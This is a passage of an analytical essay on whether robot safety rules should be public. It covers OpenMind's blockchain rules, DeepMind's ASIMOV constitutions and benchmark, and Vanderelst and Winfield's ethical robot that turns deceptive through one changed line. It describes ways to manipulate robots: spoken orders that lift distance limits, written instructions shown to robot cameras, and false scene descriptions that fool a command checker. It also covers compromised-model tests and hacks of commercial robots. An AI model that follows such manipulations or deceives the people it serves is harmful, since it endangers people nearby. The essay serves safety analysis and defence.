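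How fast a rule change reaches a robot depends on which version the robot requests. The example request in OpenMind's documentation specifies version 2. A robot that always sent this request would be protected from a malicious version 3, but it would also miss a version 3 that fixed a mistake. If a bad version did go out, the owner would have to change at least one character of the previous text before reissuing it, because the reference code rejects any set of rules it has already stored.

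The more serious problem is with compliance. Liphardt and colleagues describe a function, `checkCompliance`, that is supposed to confirm that a robot follows a rule. In the reference code, the function returns "true" if the robot has agreed to the rule. A separate record holds the robot's compliance status, but `checkCompliance` never reads it.

| Situation | Recorded compliance status | Result of `checkCompliance` |
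|---|---|---|
| The robot has not agreed to the rule | False | Error |
| The robot has agreed, and nobody has tested it | False | True |
| The robot has agreed, a test finds that it breaks the rule, and the owner records this | False | True |
| The robot has agreed, and the owner records compliance without a test | True | True |

Only the owner of a robot's identity contract can add a rule to the robot's list, so the robot does not itself agree to the rules. The code treats human members as compliant without checking.

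A developer could make `checkCompliance` consult the recorded status by changing one line, but the contract can't observe the robot, so somebody would still have to test it and report the result. The reference code assigns this job to the owner of the robot's identity contract, who is probably the robot's maker or operator. A status of "true" would then mean only that the maker or operator vouches for its own robot. The status would be stronger evidence if the code let an independent tester set it, for instance after measuring the gap the robot leaves when it stops.

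OpenMind's rules would make even an honest record hard to interpret. Liphardt and colleagues intended each rule to be a separate entry, and their example is a single sentence about keeping 1 m away from humans. But the reply shown in OpenMind's documentation decodes to a list with one 658-character entry, which contains the Three Laws, the kindness rule and the distance rule. A tester could only mark the robot as compliant with all of them or none. A robot that never hurt anyone but often came within 40 cm would get the same mark as one that knocked people over.

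The draft has fields for signed digests of the robot's software, which could show outsiders whether a robot was running the published program. But the reference code doesn't compare these digests with anything. The code also has a function that properly checks a robot's signed answer to a challenge, though a robot can register without passing that check.

Publishing the code also exposed ordinary mistakes. The function that withdraws a robot from a charter doesn't check who is calling it, so a stranger could remove somebody else's robot from the register. A service that admitted only registered robots would then refuse it, though the robot's prompt and movements wouldn't change. The code also uses several variables it never declares, so it would not compile as printed.

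A few attentive readers should have caught these mistakes, but the draft may not have had many. A topic list on Ethereum Magicians, a forum where developers discuss such proposals, appears to show 18 replies and 1,040 views for the ERC-7777 thread, with no activity after 17 November 2024. Putting rules on a public blockchain doesn't by itself attract the readers who, in Schneier's view, make open code safer.

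### Reading the rules as a reviewer and as an adversary

A safety reviewer would probably question OpenMind's exception to the distance limit, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", because it doesn't specify who may give the instruction. It could be the owner, a child, a visitor or a voice on television. The Second Law makes this worse because it requires the robot to obey "orders from humans" without distinguishing between them. The natural reading is that anybody can lift the distance limit by asking.

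The reviewer would also find that the text ranks the Three Laws against one another but doesn't rank the two additions. If someone falls and can't get up, the First Law requires the robot not to allow them to come to harm, which may mean going to them, but the distance rule requires it to stay 50 cm away. Most people would put the First Law first, and a language model probably would too, but the text should state which rule takes priority. Such conflicts would come up all the time in ordinary use, because a robot usually has to come closer than 50 cm to hand someone a cup of tea.

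Both faults are easy to fix once somebody has noticed them. The rule could let only the registered owner reduce the distance, set a minimum that nobody can override, and make an exception for emergencies. A reviewer needs to see the exact wording to suggest these changes, which is a good reason to publish the rule.

An adversary could use the same gap just by speaking to the robot, without hacking it. The simplest attack is to tell the robot to come right up to somebody. The order doesn't obviously cause harm, so the Second Law requires the robot to obey, and the distance rule makes an exception for it. A burglar could also tell the robot to open the front door, because the rules protect people from harm and the robot from damage but don't mention property or privacy. The result would be close to what Liphardt feared from a hacked robot.

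Orders can reach the robot through the camera as well. When Zhong and colleagues took their robot dogs into public places, some people held up phones with written instructions such as "bite me". The vision model described the scene as a human showing those words on a screen, and the language models did not follow the instruction. The team expects adversaries to keep trying. "Bite me" is an easy case because the First Law forbids it. The team doesn't report trying "come closer", which would be a harder test because the rules allow the robot to obey.

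Publishing the rules gives this adversary very little help, because anyone who meets the robot can ask it to come closer and see what it does, whether or not they have read them. At least for the wording, openness clearly seems to help the defender more than the attacker. The danger is a badly written exception, which would be just as easy to exploit if OpenMind kept the text secret, and much less likely to be fixed.

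### Where the rules are now

Liphardt wrote that OpenMind's robots download their rules from "the Ethereum blockchain". The company's documentation specifies a contract on Holesky, a separate blockchain where developers could test their work before using the main one. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025), Holesky opened in 2023 to test validators, the computers that approve new blocks. The foundation recommends another test network, Sepolia, for application developers.

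According to the announcement, dated 1 September 2025, most of Holesky's remaining validators would shut down two weeks after the Fusaka upgrade took effect there, and the teams that maintained the network would stop supporting it. The Ethereum Foundation had scheduled Fusaka for 1 October on Holesky, so the shutdown was planned for mid-October. Liphardt's article appeared on 14 October. Fireblocks, a firm that looks after digital assets, told its customers in *Holesky Testnet Shutdown October 2025* that it would stop supporting the network on 31 October.

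Holesky has therefore almost certainly stopped working as a public network. Someone may still have a copy of its data and answer requests from it, but no robot should depend on that. A blockchain protects its records only while enough people keep running it, and the people who ran Holesky were always free to retire it.

In March 2026, OpenMind's *Asimov Governance* still listed Holesky as the location of the rules and gave no replacement. People can read the rules on that page, but OpenMind can edit it at any time, and readers can no longer check it against an independent record. The company could fix this by putting the text on Ethereum's main network, where it would pay a fee for each change.

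It is less clear what happened to robots that still requested rules from Holesky. When the download fails, OM1's function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". OpenMind doesn't specify whether the robot should then stop, use a saved copy or carry on. Since every configuration file must contain the second, local set of rules, the robot could well carry on with those alone, and its owner might not notice any difference. The Nav2 speed filter is more cautious by default and stops the robot when a sensor stops sending data. A developer could add a similar safeguard to OM1 by preventing the robot from moving until it had either fresh rules or a saved copy with a valid signature.

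Newer robots may not download the rules at all. OpenMind had documented the download for the Python version of OM1, but by July 2026 it had rewritten OM1 in another programming language, Go, and stopped maintaining the Python version. The Go version still lacked several of the Python version's features. Finding out whether a robot running the current OM1 downloads public rules would require checking the code.

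## Google DeepMind's published robot constitutions

OpenMind based its robot constitution on Asimov's laws and did not measure what difference the rules made. At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of 339 constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They published examples of the rules and the data for testing them. The paper came out in March 2025, and they presented a peer-reviewed version at the Conference on Robot Learning that September.

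The constitutions cover semantic safety, which means avoiding everyday dangers that people recognize by common sense. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and no formula for separation distance will prevent either mistake. An engineer could never list all such dangers, so the team had AI models write the rules. The constitution then goes at the start of the prompt for the model that controls the robot.

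The team argues that AI models should be given these rules even if they know enough to write them, because models differ in what they know, the small, fast models suited to robots may know less about safety, and people can read and edit a written constitution. The last reason also supports public inspection, provided that the text is short enough for people to read.

### Rules from pictures of dangerous scenes

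The team produced most of its rules from pictures, in four steps:

1. The researchers took a still from videos of ordinary homes and offices, which robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles text and images, proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a dining table. An image generator made the change.
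3. Gemini invented a role for the robot, such as a butler clearing the table, and wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for it. One of the bad ones was to grab the chainsaw and swing it around.
4. Gemini also wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

The list of candidate rules is long and has many near-duplicates. A merging program adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. For some constitutions, the team used rules drawn from the plots of 824 science-fiction works, as a language model reproduced them from its training.

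A sensible rule can give the wrong result in an unusual case. Read strictly, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient who will die without an operation. The team had a language model invent a situation in which a rule fails, amend the rule to handle it, and then look for another failure. For the First Law, the model added that the robot should minimise harm. After up to ten rounds, the rules were more general and much wordier.

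### The ASIMOV benchmark

Each question in the team's test, the ASIMOV benchmark, describes or shows a situation, gives an instruction, and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. The situations come from the altered pictures, injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. A model's score is the share of its answers that match the reference answers, which the paper treats as human judgements. People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set, which the team used for its comparisons.

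The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to help write both the questions and the rules, and they also tested it on the questions. They built the constitutions only from training examples that do not appear in the validation set, but a hazard that Gemini overlooks will probably still be missing from both the rules and the questions. The hospital reports help because they start from real accidents. So does a small set of 159 instructions that the team collected by hand, in which the right answer depends on the picture.

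No robot moves during the ASIMOV test, so a model could answer every question about knives correctly and still drop one when controlling a robot arm. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, criticizes benchmarks that score text in general for covering little of what happens when a machine carries out an instruction. It also points out that a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot.

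Because the test is published, outsiders can put its questions to another company's model, substitute a different constitution, or dispute the reference answers, none of which OpenMind's blockchain allowed. TensorFlow's *asimov_dilemmas_auto_val* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of datasets, contains 34 dilemmas with answers and ready-made prompts, both with and without a constitution. TensorFlow's *asimov multimodal manual val* provides the same for the hand-collected pictures.

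Outsiders cannot repeat the paper's best result from the paper alone, because the winning constitution is longer than the paper and is not printed in full. The highest-scoring constitution in the appendix has 128 rules from science fiction, and the team edited it slightly before release. Repeating the best result exactly would also require Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google controls.

### What the constitutions changed

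Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution under two conditions. In the normal condition, Gemini simply answered the questions. In the other, the prompt told Gemini to play a bad person whose sense of good and bad was reversed, while still obeying its constitution if it had one. This was meant to simulate a compromised model. These are six of the results:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal condition | Simulated bad model | Average |
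|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Do what most humans would do, and don't do what they wouldn't | 77 | 85.0% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 science-fiction rules, merged | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| 32 science-fiction rules, merged, then amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, merged, then amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

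The 84.3% in the paper's abstract is an average of the two conditions. In the normal condition, constitutions made little difference. Gemini gave the wrong answer about one time in six without a constitution, and about one time in eight with the best one. Even the lower error rate would be far too high for a robot's only protection against hurting people.

The large gap in the bad-model column is partly an effect of the wording. The researchers asked Gemini whether the instruction was undesirable when there was no constitution, and whether it violated the constitution when there was one. A model that has been told to call good things bad should get the first question wrong. If Gemini had reversed all its normal answers, its score would have fallen to 16.4%. The second question is about what the constitution forbids, and the prompt told Gemini to keep obeying the constitution. Sermanet and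 colleagues acknowledge that the model without a constitution is at a disadvantage.

The 77-character constitution is a fairer baseline because it contains almost no information but comes with the same question as the others. It doubled the bad-model score to 66.8%, slightly more than Asimov's laws achieved. Over this baseline, the best constitution added about 14 points with the simulated bad model and less than 3 in the normal condition. The benefit is still real but much smaller than the rise from 33.6% to 80.9% suggests.

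The paper offers a plausible explanation for why detailed rules help. A model with a reversed idea of goodness can't use the rule "Do what a good person would do", but it would understand "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way as any other model that can recognise a fence.

The bad-model condition simulates a fault in the model. The fault is mild because the model was told to go on respecting its constitution. This does not test whether publishing the rules is safe, because an outsider who has read them would face a normal model and look for a harmful instruction that no rule forbids. To measure how much publication helps such outsiders, researchers could give two groups of testers the same robot model and show only one group the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their scores are not evidence for or against keeping a constitution secret.

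### Length against readability

The best constitution has about 298,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words at six characters per word, counting spaces. Its 128 rules average nearly 400 words each. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about three and a half hours. The constitution of 12,545 characters would take about nine minutes and scores 82.3%, compared with 84.3% for the best one.

A reviewer has to compare a constitution's rules with one another as well as read each one, because two reasonable rules can conflict. Checking every pair would mean 496 comparisons for a 32-rule constitution and 8,128 for one with 128 rules. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should carefully review a constitution before using it. Their highest-scoring constitution is the hardest for the public to inspect because, as they admit, it is very long for anyone to read and analyse.

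The extra two points may not mean much, even ignoring inspection. If the scores are based on the 1,140 human-labelled instructions, chance alone could move a score in the normal condition by about two points either way. The team also chose the winner from 339 candidates based on its results on these same questions, which tends to inflate the winner's score.

Most of the length comes from amending. One constitution of 32 rules from pictures began with 2,990 characters and an average score of 68.7%:

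| Rounds of amending | Length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,990 | 68.7% |
| 1 | 5,813 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 9,852 | 77.9% |
| 5 | 33,776 | 80.6% |
| 10 | 66,803 | 81.3% |

The first round of amendments brought most of the gain, and the last five doubled the constitution's length and added 0.7 points. Amending made some other constitutions worse. The 32 science-fiction rules scored 82.3% after two rounds but 78.1% after five, when they were nearly three times as long. The score for Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% over ten rounds.

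Short constitutions also did well on the hospital-injury questions. In the normal condition, Gemini scored 89.7% without a constitution and 94.7% with a generated one called Robot-Constitution-6 (the name suggests six rules). Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6%. Robot-Constitution-6 also raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 93.2%.

A long constitution also takes up much of the model's prompt. Language models process text as tokens, word fragments that average about four characters, so the longest constitution comes to roughly 75,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for a system that plans robots' tasks, gives an input limit of 128,000 tokens. The constitution would leave less than half of that for instructions and images, and processing it would slow down every decision.

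A short constitution lets an ordinary reader find real gaps. The original 32 rules derived from pictures, printed in the appendix, take about two minutes to read. One forbids putting non-compostable items in compost bins, but none mentions privacy or letting strangers into a house. The 64-rule version partly fills this gap by forbidding the robot to access confidential information without permission.

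Readers can also trace a mistake to a particular rule if the model has to name the rule it applied. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana and cited rule 35, treating the banana as a fragile item protected by that rule. The owner of a kitchen robot could quickly reword the rule. Finding the cause would be much harder if the rule were 400 words long and overlapped with a dozen others, as amended rules tend to do.

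A maker could avoid much of this conflict by writing separate constitutions for separate places. Sermanet and colleagues favour this for other reasons, since a rule that suits a hospital may be wrong for a factory. One generated rule forbade the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would severely limit most robots but might be right for some healthcare buildings. A factory's constitution could leave out the compost bins and state exactly where the robot may go. It would be shorter, and its specific rules would depend less on the model's judgment if the team's explanation of the bad-model results is correct.

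### A separate module that checks commands

Sermanet and colleagues do not think a constitution can protect anyone by itself. They propose giving the robot a "safety brain", a guarded module that is physically independent of the main model and has its own copy of the constitution. The main model or a remote operator would send each command to this module, which would check it against the constitution and the robot's surroundings and pass it on to the motors only if it found no violation. The module would also check what the robot was about to say to people.

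The team has not built this system, but it has tested the checking step. Earlier researchers had manipulated a robot's language model into producing seven dangerous driving commands. A second model caught five of them without a constitution and all seven with some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when the researchers told it to reason step by step and treat every situation as real. Seven commands are too few to rank constitutions, but the result suggests that a second check is useful even without written rules.

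The paper warns that the module works only if it can trust its inputs, such as the camera images. If a robot has to rely on a written description, and someone tells it that the bomb on its back is a cake to deliver, a rule against harming people won't stop the delivery, because delivering a cake harms nobody. The attacker only has to control what the robot is told about the world, and doesn't need to be able to read or change the constitution.

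The team suggests detecting changes to the constitution by computing a digest of the robot's copy and regularly comparing it with official versions on trusted servers. Neither this check nor the rest of the proposed design depends on keeping the rules secret. The team left the security of the whole system to later work.

### Whether the rules of deployed models are public

Sermanet and colleagues labelled their constitutions as research material and advised against using them where people need safety guarantees. Google DeepMind has since released several generations of robot models and has published much more about how it tests them than about the rules they follow.

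The first of these releases came out at the same time as the constitutions. According to the technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind further trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on questions like those in ASIMOV. Such training can make a model safer, but it produces no list of rules for anyone to read. Outsiders can study the published examples but must test the model to find out what it learned from them.

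*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. It adds questions about the limits of a particular robot body, which the model receives as written instructions. In one type of question, the model points to the items in a picture that it may handle under those limits. In another, it watches a video and identifies the last moment when somebody could have prevented an injury. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to write out their reasoning about such limits before answering. The written reasoning lets a reader follow one decision, but it doesn't show which rule the model will apply to the next one.

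*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises the weaknesses that ASIMOV-2.0 found in models. They understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. The smaller models that run on the robot did worse than large ones in data centres, which supports Sermanet and colleagues' point that small models may need written rules.

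Google DeepMind's later documents set out several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot that reasons about safety before acting and has separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions. For conversation, the robot relies on the general safety policies for Gemini models, which cover hate speech, sexual content and the disclosure of personal information. Those policies have little to do with how close a robot's arm may come to a person.

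The newest models date from 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. Among other things, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests to the model that moves the robot, and whether it asks a person for help when unsure. *ARC* objects that passing such a test does not certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a given site.

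This announcement, the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, and *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind's public account of its safety measures, do not contain a robot constitution or mention that the model uses one. The card refers readers to a separate safety technical report for details of the new tests. People who rely on the card and the announcements therefore cannot tell whether the deployed model has a written constitution, let alone judge its wording.

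Researchers can test the planning model because Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 to developers over the internet. They could ask it the ASIMOV questions with and without one of the published constitutions. But according to Parada, only early-access partners can use the models that move the robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the version that runs on the robot is limited to a select group of trusted testers.

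The behaviour closest to OpenMind's 50 cm rule appears in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. It does not give the distance, and Parada writes only that the robot stops if someone comes "too closely". Google DeepMind's safety page describes an earlier form of this feature as research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and the company tells users of the new model not to rely on it for safety-critical work. A company that builds a product on the model therefore has to set and enforce the actual limits itself, and it can decide whether to let others read them.

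## An ethical robot turned hostile by one changed line

Google DeepMind's team left the security of its rule-checking design to later work. An older, much simpler experiment shows what can go wrong when someone changes a robot's rule. For *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a robot that helped a player win a game, then changed one line of its code so that it made the player lose.

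In 2014, a BBC presenter asked Alan Winfield whether someone who could make an ethical robot could also make an unethical one. Winfield wrote in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that the answer was obviously yes, but that he had not realised how easy it would be.

### A game with two buttons

Vanderelst and Winfield based their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They put two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, in a 3 by 2.5 m arena with two large buttons on the floor. One Nao stood in for a human player, who had to walk onto a button without knowing which was correct. The other was the player's assistant, and the researchers told it the correct button before each round.

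The assistant had an extra program, the Ethical Layer, which went through three steps about once a second:

1. It listed five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the player was heading for whichever button was closest to the current direction of travel, and would switch to any button the assistant pointed to. If the robots' paths came within 0.5 m of each other, it expected both to stop there, because each had its own obstacle avoidance.
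3. It scored the outcomes and chose the action with the highest score, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score for each robot was

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is the robot's final distance from the wrong button in metres. A player standing on the wrong button has $d=0$, which gives a score of 0.08. The score rises to 0.5 at a quarter of a metre and 0.92 at half a metre, and at 2 m it is practically 1.

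Suppose the buttons are 2 m apart and the player sets off for the wrong one. If the assistant does nothing, the player will reach it and score 0.08. If the assistant points to the correct button, the player will switch and score about 1. The difference is well above 0.2, so the assistant waves its arms towards the correct button. When the player is already heading for the correct button, no action can improve the score, and in the trials the assistant did nothing.

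The program calculated one score for the player, $q_h$, and another for the assistant, $q_e$. A single line determined which of them the assistant tried to maximise. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line:

| Version | Score to maximise | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_h$ | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the correct button, and the player switches |
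| Competitive | $q_e$ | Assistant goes to the correct button and blocks the player | Assistant goes to the correct button, and the player ends up on the wrong one |
| Aggressive | $-q_h$ | Assistant points to the wrong button, and the player switches | Assistant does nothing |

The competitive assistant scores 0.08 if it walks to the wrong button and about 1 if it walks to the correct one, so it takes the correct button whatever the player does. The aggressive assistant differs from the ethical one only by a minus sign. It scores about −1 for leaving a player to reach the correct button and −0.08 for pointing to the wrong one. The second score is higher, so it misleads the player.

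The researchers published the paths from three runs of each of the six combinations. This is enough to demonstrate the effect, but the set-up made it easy to produce. The "human" was a robot that always accepted the assistant's advice, and the program used four overhead cameras to track the robots' positions. The changed line did not affect obstacle avoidance, so the aggressive assistant could give bad advice but would still avoid walking into the player.

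### Whether explicit rules make a robot more vulnerable

In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots. They were much more doubtful in the conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), where they questioned whether driverless cars and other safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield (2018) wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

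His doubts are about explicitly ethical robots, which choose between actions by applying ethical rules, as the Nao assistant did. He still wants all robots to be implicitly ethical, meaning that their designers have tried to keep them from doing harm, whether or not the robots apply ethical rules themselves.

Winfield describes three risks. A manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits its customers. A user or support engineer might choose harmful settings. The most serious risk, in his view, is that hackers might change the rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. He concedes that hackers can also attack cars without explicit rules, but he thinks those would be much harder to turn into weapons. Explicit rules concentrate a robot's behaviour in a few lines, which he says makes it "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack".

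He put this a little more cautiously in his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). He calls the few lines "a single point of vulnerability" but describes ethical robots as "unusually" vulnerable, because the consequences of an attack could be so dangerous.

The experiment doesn't support the comparison with other robots, because Vanderelst and Winfield did not try to turn a robot without an Ethical Layer against anyone. Some robots without one also have a single point of vulnerability. For example, one command switches off the Create 3's speed and reversing limits. Reversing an ethical score is worse than removing a limit, since the robot then uses its predictions about people against them. But a driverless car has to predict what pedestrians will do even without ethical rules, so an intruder could still misuse those predictions.

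Systems that learn their behaviour can also go wrong without anyone changing their code. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. This let users change its behaviour in ways its designers had not intended. Users quickly taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch.

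Keeping the rules in a few lines also helps the defender. A reviewer who saw the aggressive version of the Nao rule would notice the minus sign immediately, but would have no such line to check if the same behaviour were spread across the millions of numbers in a trained model.

### Encryption and a server check

Winfield suggests two defences against hacking. The first is to protect the rules with strong encryption, so that only someone with the right key can read them. But the robot has to decrypt the rules to use them. If it does this by itself, every robot sold must contain the key or a chip that can use it.

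Encryption also protects mainly against reading. With some common methods, a person who knows the original text can change chosen characters in the encrypted file without the key, so an intruder who had read the published rule could turn a plus into a minus. Publication would then help the attacker, but only because the maker had used encryption where a digital signature was needed. A signature check would reject the altered file, and so would an encryption method that detects changes.

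The second defence is for the robot to connect to a secure server to authenticate its rules. In Vanderelst and Winfield's preprint, a failed check disables the robot, but in the conference version and in Winfield's 2018 article, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them.

The later design lets an attacker remove the rules without changing anything. If a robot treats a lost connection as a failed check, someone can disable its explicit ethical rules by jamming its network signal. In the Nao game, the player would only lose a helper. Losing the rules would be more serious for a robot that relied on them to avoid hurting people.

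With the preprint's design, the same jammer could stop every robot in the area. Stopping is safer for a machine standing on the floor, but not for every robot. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, warns against simply switching off the motors of a robot under attack, because it might be a car on a motorway or a drone above a crowd. A saved copy of the rules with a valid signature would avoid both problems, as it would for OpenMind's robots.

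Winfield doesn't expect either defence to stop the most determined hackers, who may steal the keys. He concludes that engineering alone cannot make ethical robots secure and that they will also need regulation.

### What hiding the rule would add

Vanderelst and Winfield could produce the competitive or aggressive robot only because they had write access to their own program. If the rule had been secret, an intruder would have needed some time to find the right line. That delay would add some security, but probably not much, because anyone who knows that a robot picks the action with the highest score can guess that a minus sign will make it pick the worst one. An intruder with full write access could also replace the whole program. Researchers have broken into commercial robots, which shows that closed code does not reliably keep such intruders out.

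Even if the maker has blocked all changes, someone who reads the rule can still try to trick the robot. Winfield also mentions this risk, though he considers hacking more serious. The Nao assistant would be easy to trick because it relies on being told which button is correct. If somebody told it the wrong button was correct, it would direct the player away from the correct button and do nothing when the player headed for the wrong one. The aggressive version behaves the same way, but the tricked robot's code is unchanged and would pass any signature check.

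The trickster wouldn't need to know the formula, only that the assistant tries to help. Colledanchise gives a similar example, in which a domestic robot is on its way home from a pharmacy and criminals steer it into an alley by repeatedly putting cardboard boxes in its way. They only need to have seen that it goes around obstacles. Hiding the rule would not prevent either trick, but checking the information the robot receives might.

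But publishing the rule also lets readers find faults in it. The Nao score measures the player's distance from the wrong button, not from the correct one. A player stuck 1 m from the wrong button scores 0.9994, almost the same as one who has won. If a real assistant used this score, someone should ask whether its designers meant to value those outcomes almost equally.

The formula also doesn't fully determine what the assistant does. When the player is heading for the correct button, doing nothing and pointing to that button have the same predicted outcome, and so the same score. The paper doesn't explain how the program breaks ties. The code would show this, but the preprint has "XXX" where the web address for the promised code should be.

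### A script that regulators can read

Winfield worried about hacking but did not recommend secret rules. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, he calls transparency important for all robots, and he later helped describe IEEE's transparency standard. With Charisi, Dennis and others, he also proposed a way for regulators to read a robot's ethical rules.

Charisi and colleagues suggest writing the rules in a standard "Ethics Markup Language", perhaps based on XML, a common format that both people and programs can read. The robot would carry the script in a form the regulator could open and compare with official standards, although no such standards existed at the time. The maker would have to secure the script against hackers. Charisi and colleagues don't specify how, but a digital signature would secure the script without hiding it.

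A few months later, Winfield gave an "XML like script" as an example of a danger, because a user or engineer might edit it. The two positions are compatible if the regulator can read the rules and only the authorised issuer can change them. But Charisi and colleagues think users of care robots might be allowed to adjust some ethical settings, such as how much privacy they want, which conflicts with the recommendation in Winfield's 2018 article to have no adjustable settings. A maker could compromise by offering a few tested presets and signing each one.

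Another reason to make rules readable, according to Colledanchise, is that people make fewer programming errors when a robot's behaviour is easy to read. He cites a study of how end users create task plans for robots, so the evidence is about people who write the instructions and may not apply to outsiders who inspect them. Yet he thinks users should not be able to change "or even visualize" the behaviours that protect a robot from attack, because careless or malicious users may create dangerous behaviour. This is a good argument against letting users change these behaviours, but it doesn't explain why users shouldn't see them. If an owner can't see that a robot is meant to stop when it overheats, they may well think it is broken when it does.

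The regulator's script would do less to guard against dishonest manufacturers. Winfield compares this risk to the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal and says that no technical step would remove it, though the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught is a deterrent. That deterrent works only if someone can detect the deception, and a manufacturer could show the regulator a harmless script while putting the minus sign elsewhere in the program.

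Finding that sign requires checking the program itself. One method is model checking, in which software checks whether every possible run of a program meets a formal requirement. For the Nao assistant, the requirement might be that it never points to the wrong button. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on verifying a similar layer, which removes a robot's less ethical options. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, later designed an ethical layer to be transparent and verifiable from the start. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) deposited the model-checking files for that work in a university data catalogue.

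Charisi and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally verify an entire complex robot, especially one that learns, but they think verification is feasible for core parts that follow explicit rules. Such a check would catch the minus sign if the regulator ran it on the code installed in the robots rather than on a copy from the manufacturer.

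## Security flaws found in closed commercial robots

Three groups of researchers have looked for serious flaws in commercial robots whose code is closed, and each found a way to take control of the robots. If closing the code protected a robot well, people who had never seen the code would rarely find such flaws.

### What outsiders found

The most thorough study, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, examined a factory arm from ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering company. Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, had no inside knowledge and relied on ABB's compiled software and free documentation. They found that an intruder on the robot's network could take over its controller, change settings that affect safety, and make the operator's screen show the motors as off when they were on.

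ABB had wired the emergency stop to a board made mostly of relays and fixed circuits. An operator who noticed something wrong could therefore still halt the arm, and publishing the circuit diagram would not change that. The false display is dangerous because it could keep the operator from noticing until the arm was already moving.

A second team, from the security company IOActive, spent six months testing software from six robot makers, including firmware, the compiled software built into a robot. The most serious result concerned arms from Universal Robots that work beside people without a cage. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* (2017) reports that an intruder could remotely change the arms' safety limits and disable their emergency buttons.

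Universal Robots replied that its products "undergo rigorous safety certification", according to Fortune (2017). Such certification is weak reassurance about intruders, because none of the safety standards for industrial robots at the time explicitly covered deliberate attacks, as Quarta and colleagues point out.

The third group examined robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree, with little cooperation from the company. MITRE's official entry for the flaw they found, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), credits Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov. The flaw gave a nearby intruder complete control over a robot, which could then infect others, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Such an intruder could change any limit that the robot keeps in software.

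Earlier in 2025, two researchers had reported an apparent backdoor, a hidden way in, on Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), it let anyone spy on customers around the world. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* gives Unitree's version of what seems to be the same episode, saying that hackers illegally obtained the management keys for an outside cloud service that the Go1 used. Neither version is a reason to hide a robot's safety rules. If the researchers are right, closed code hid a backdoor that the manufacturer itself had installed. If Unitree is right, the failure was the loss of a key, and Kerckhoffs agreed that keys must stay secret.

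The danger in all these cases came from write access. Universal Robots' user guide explains the arm's safety settings, but reading it doesn't let anyone change them.

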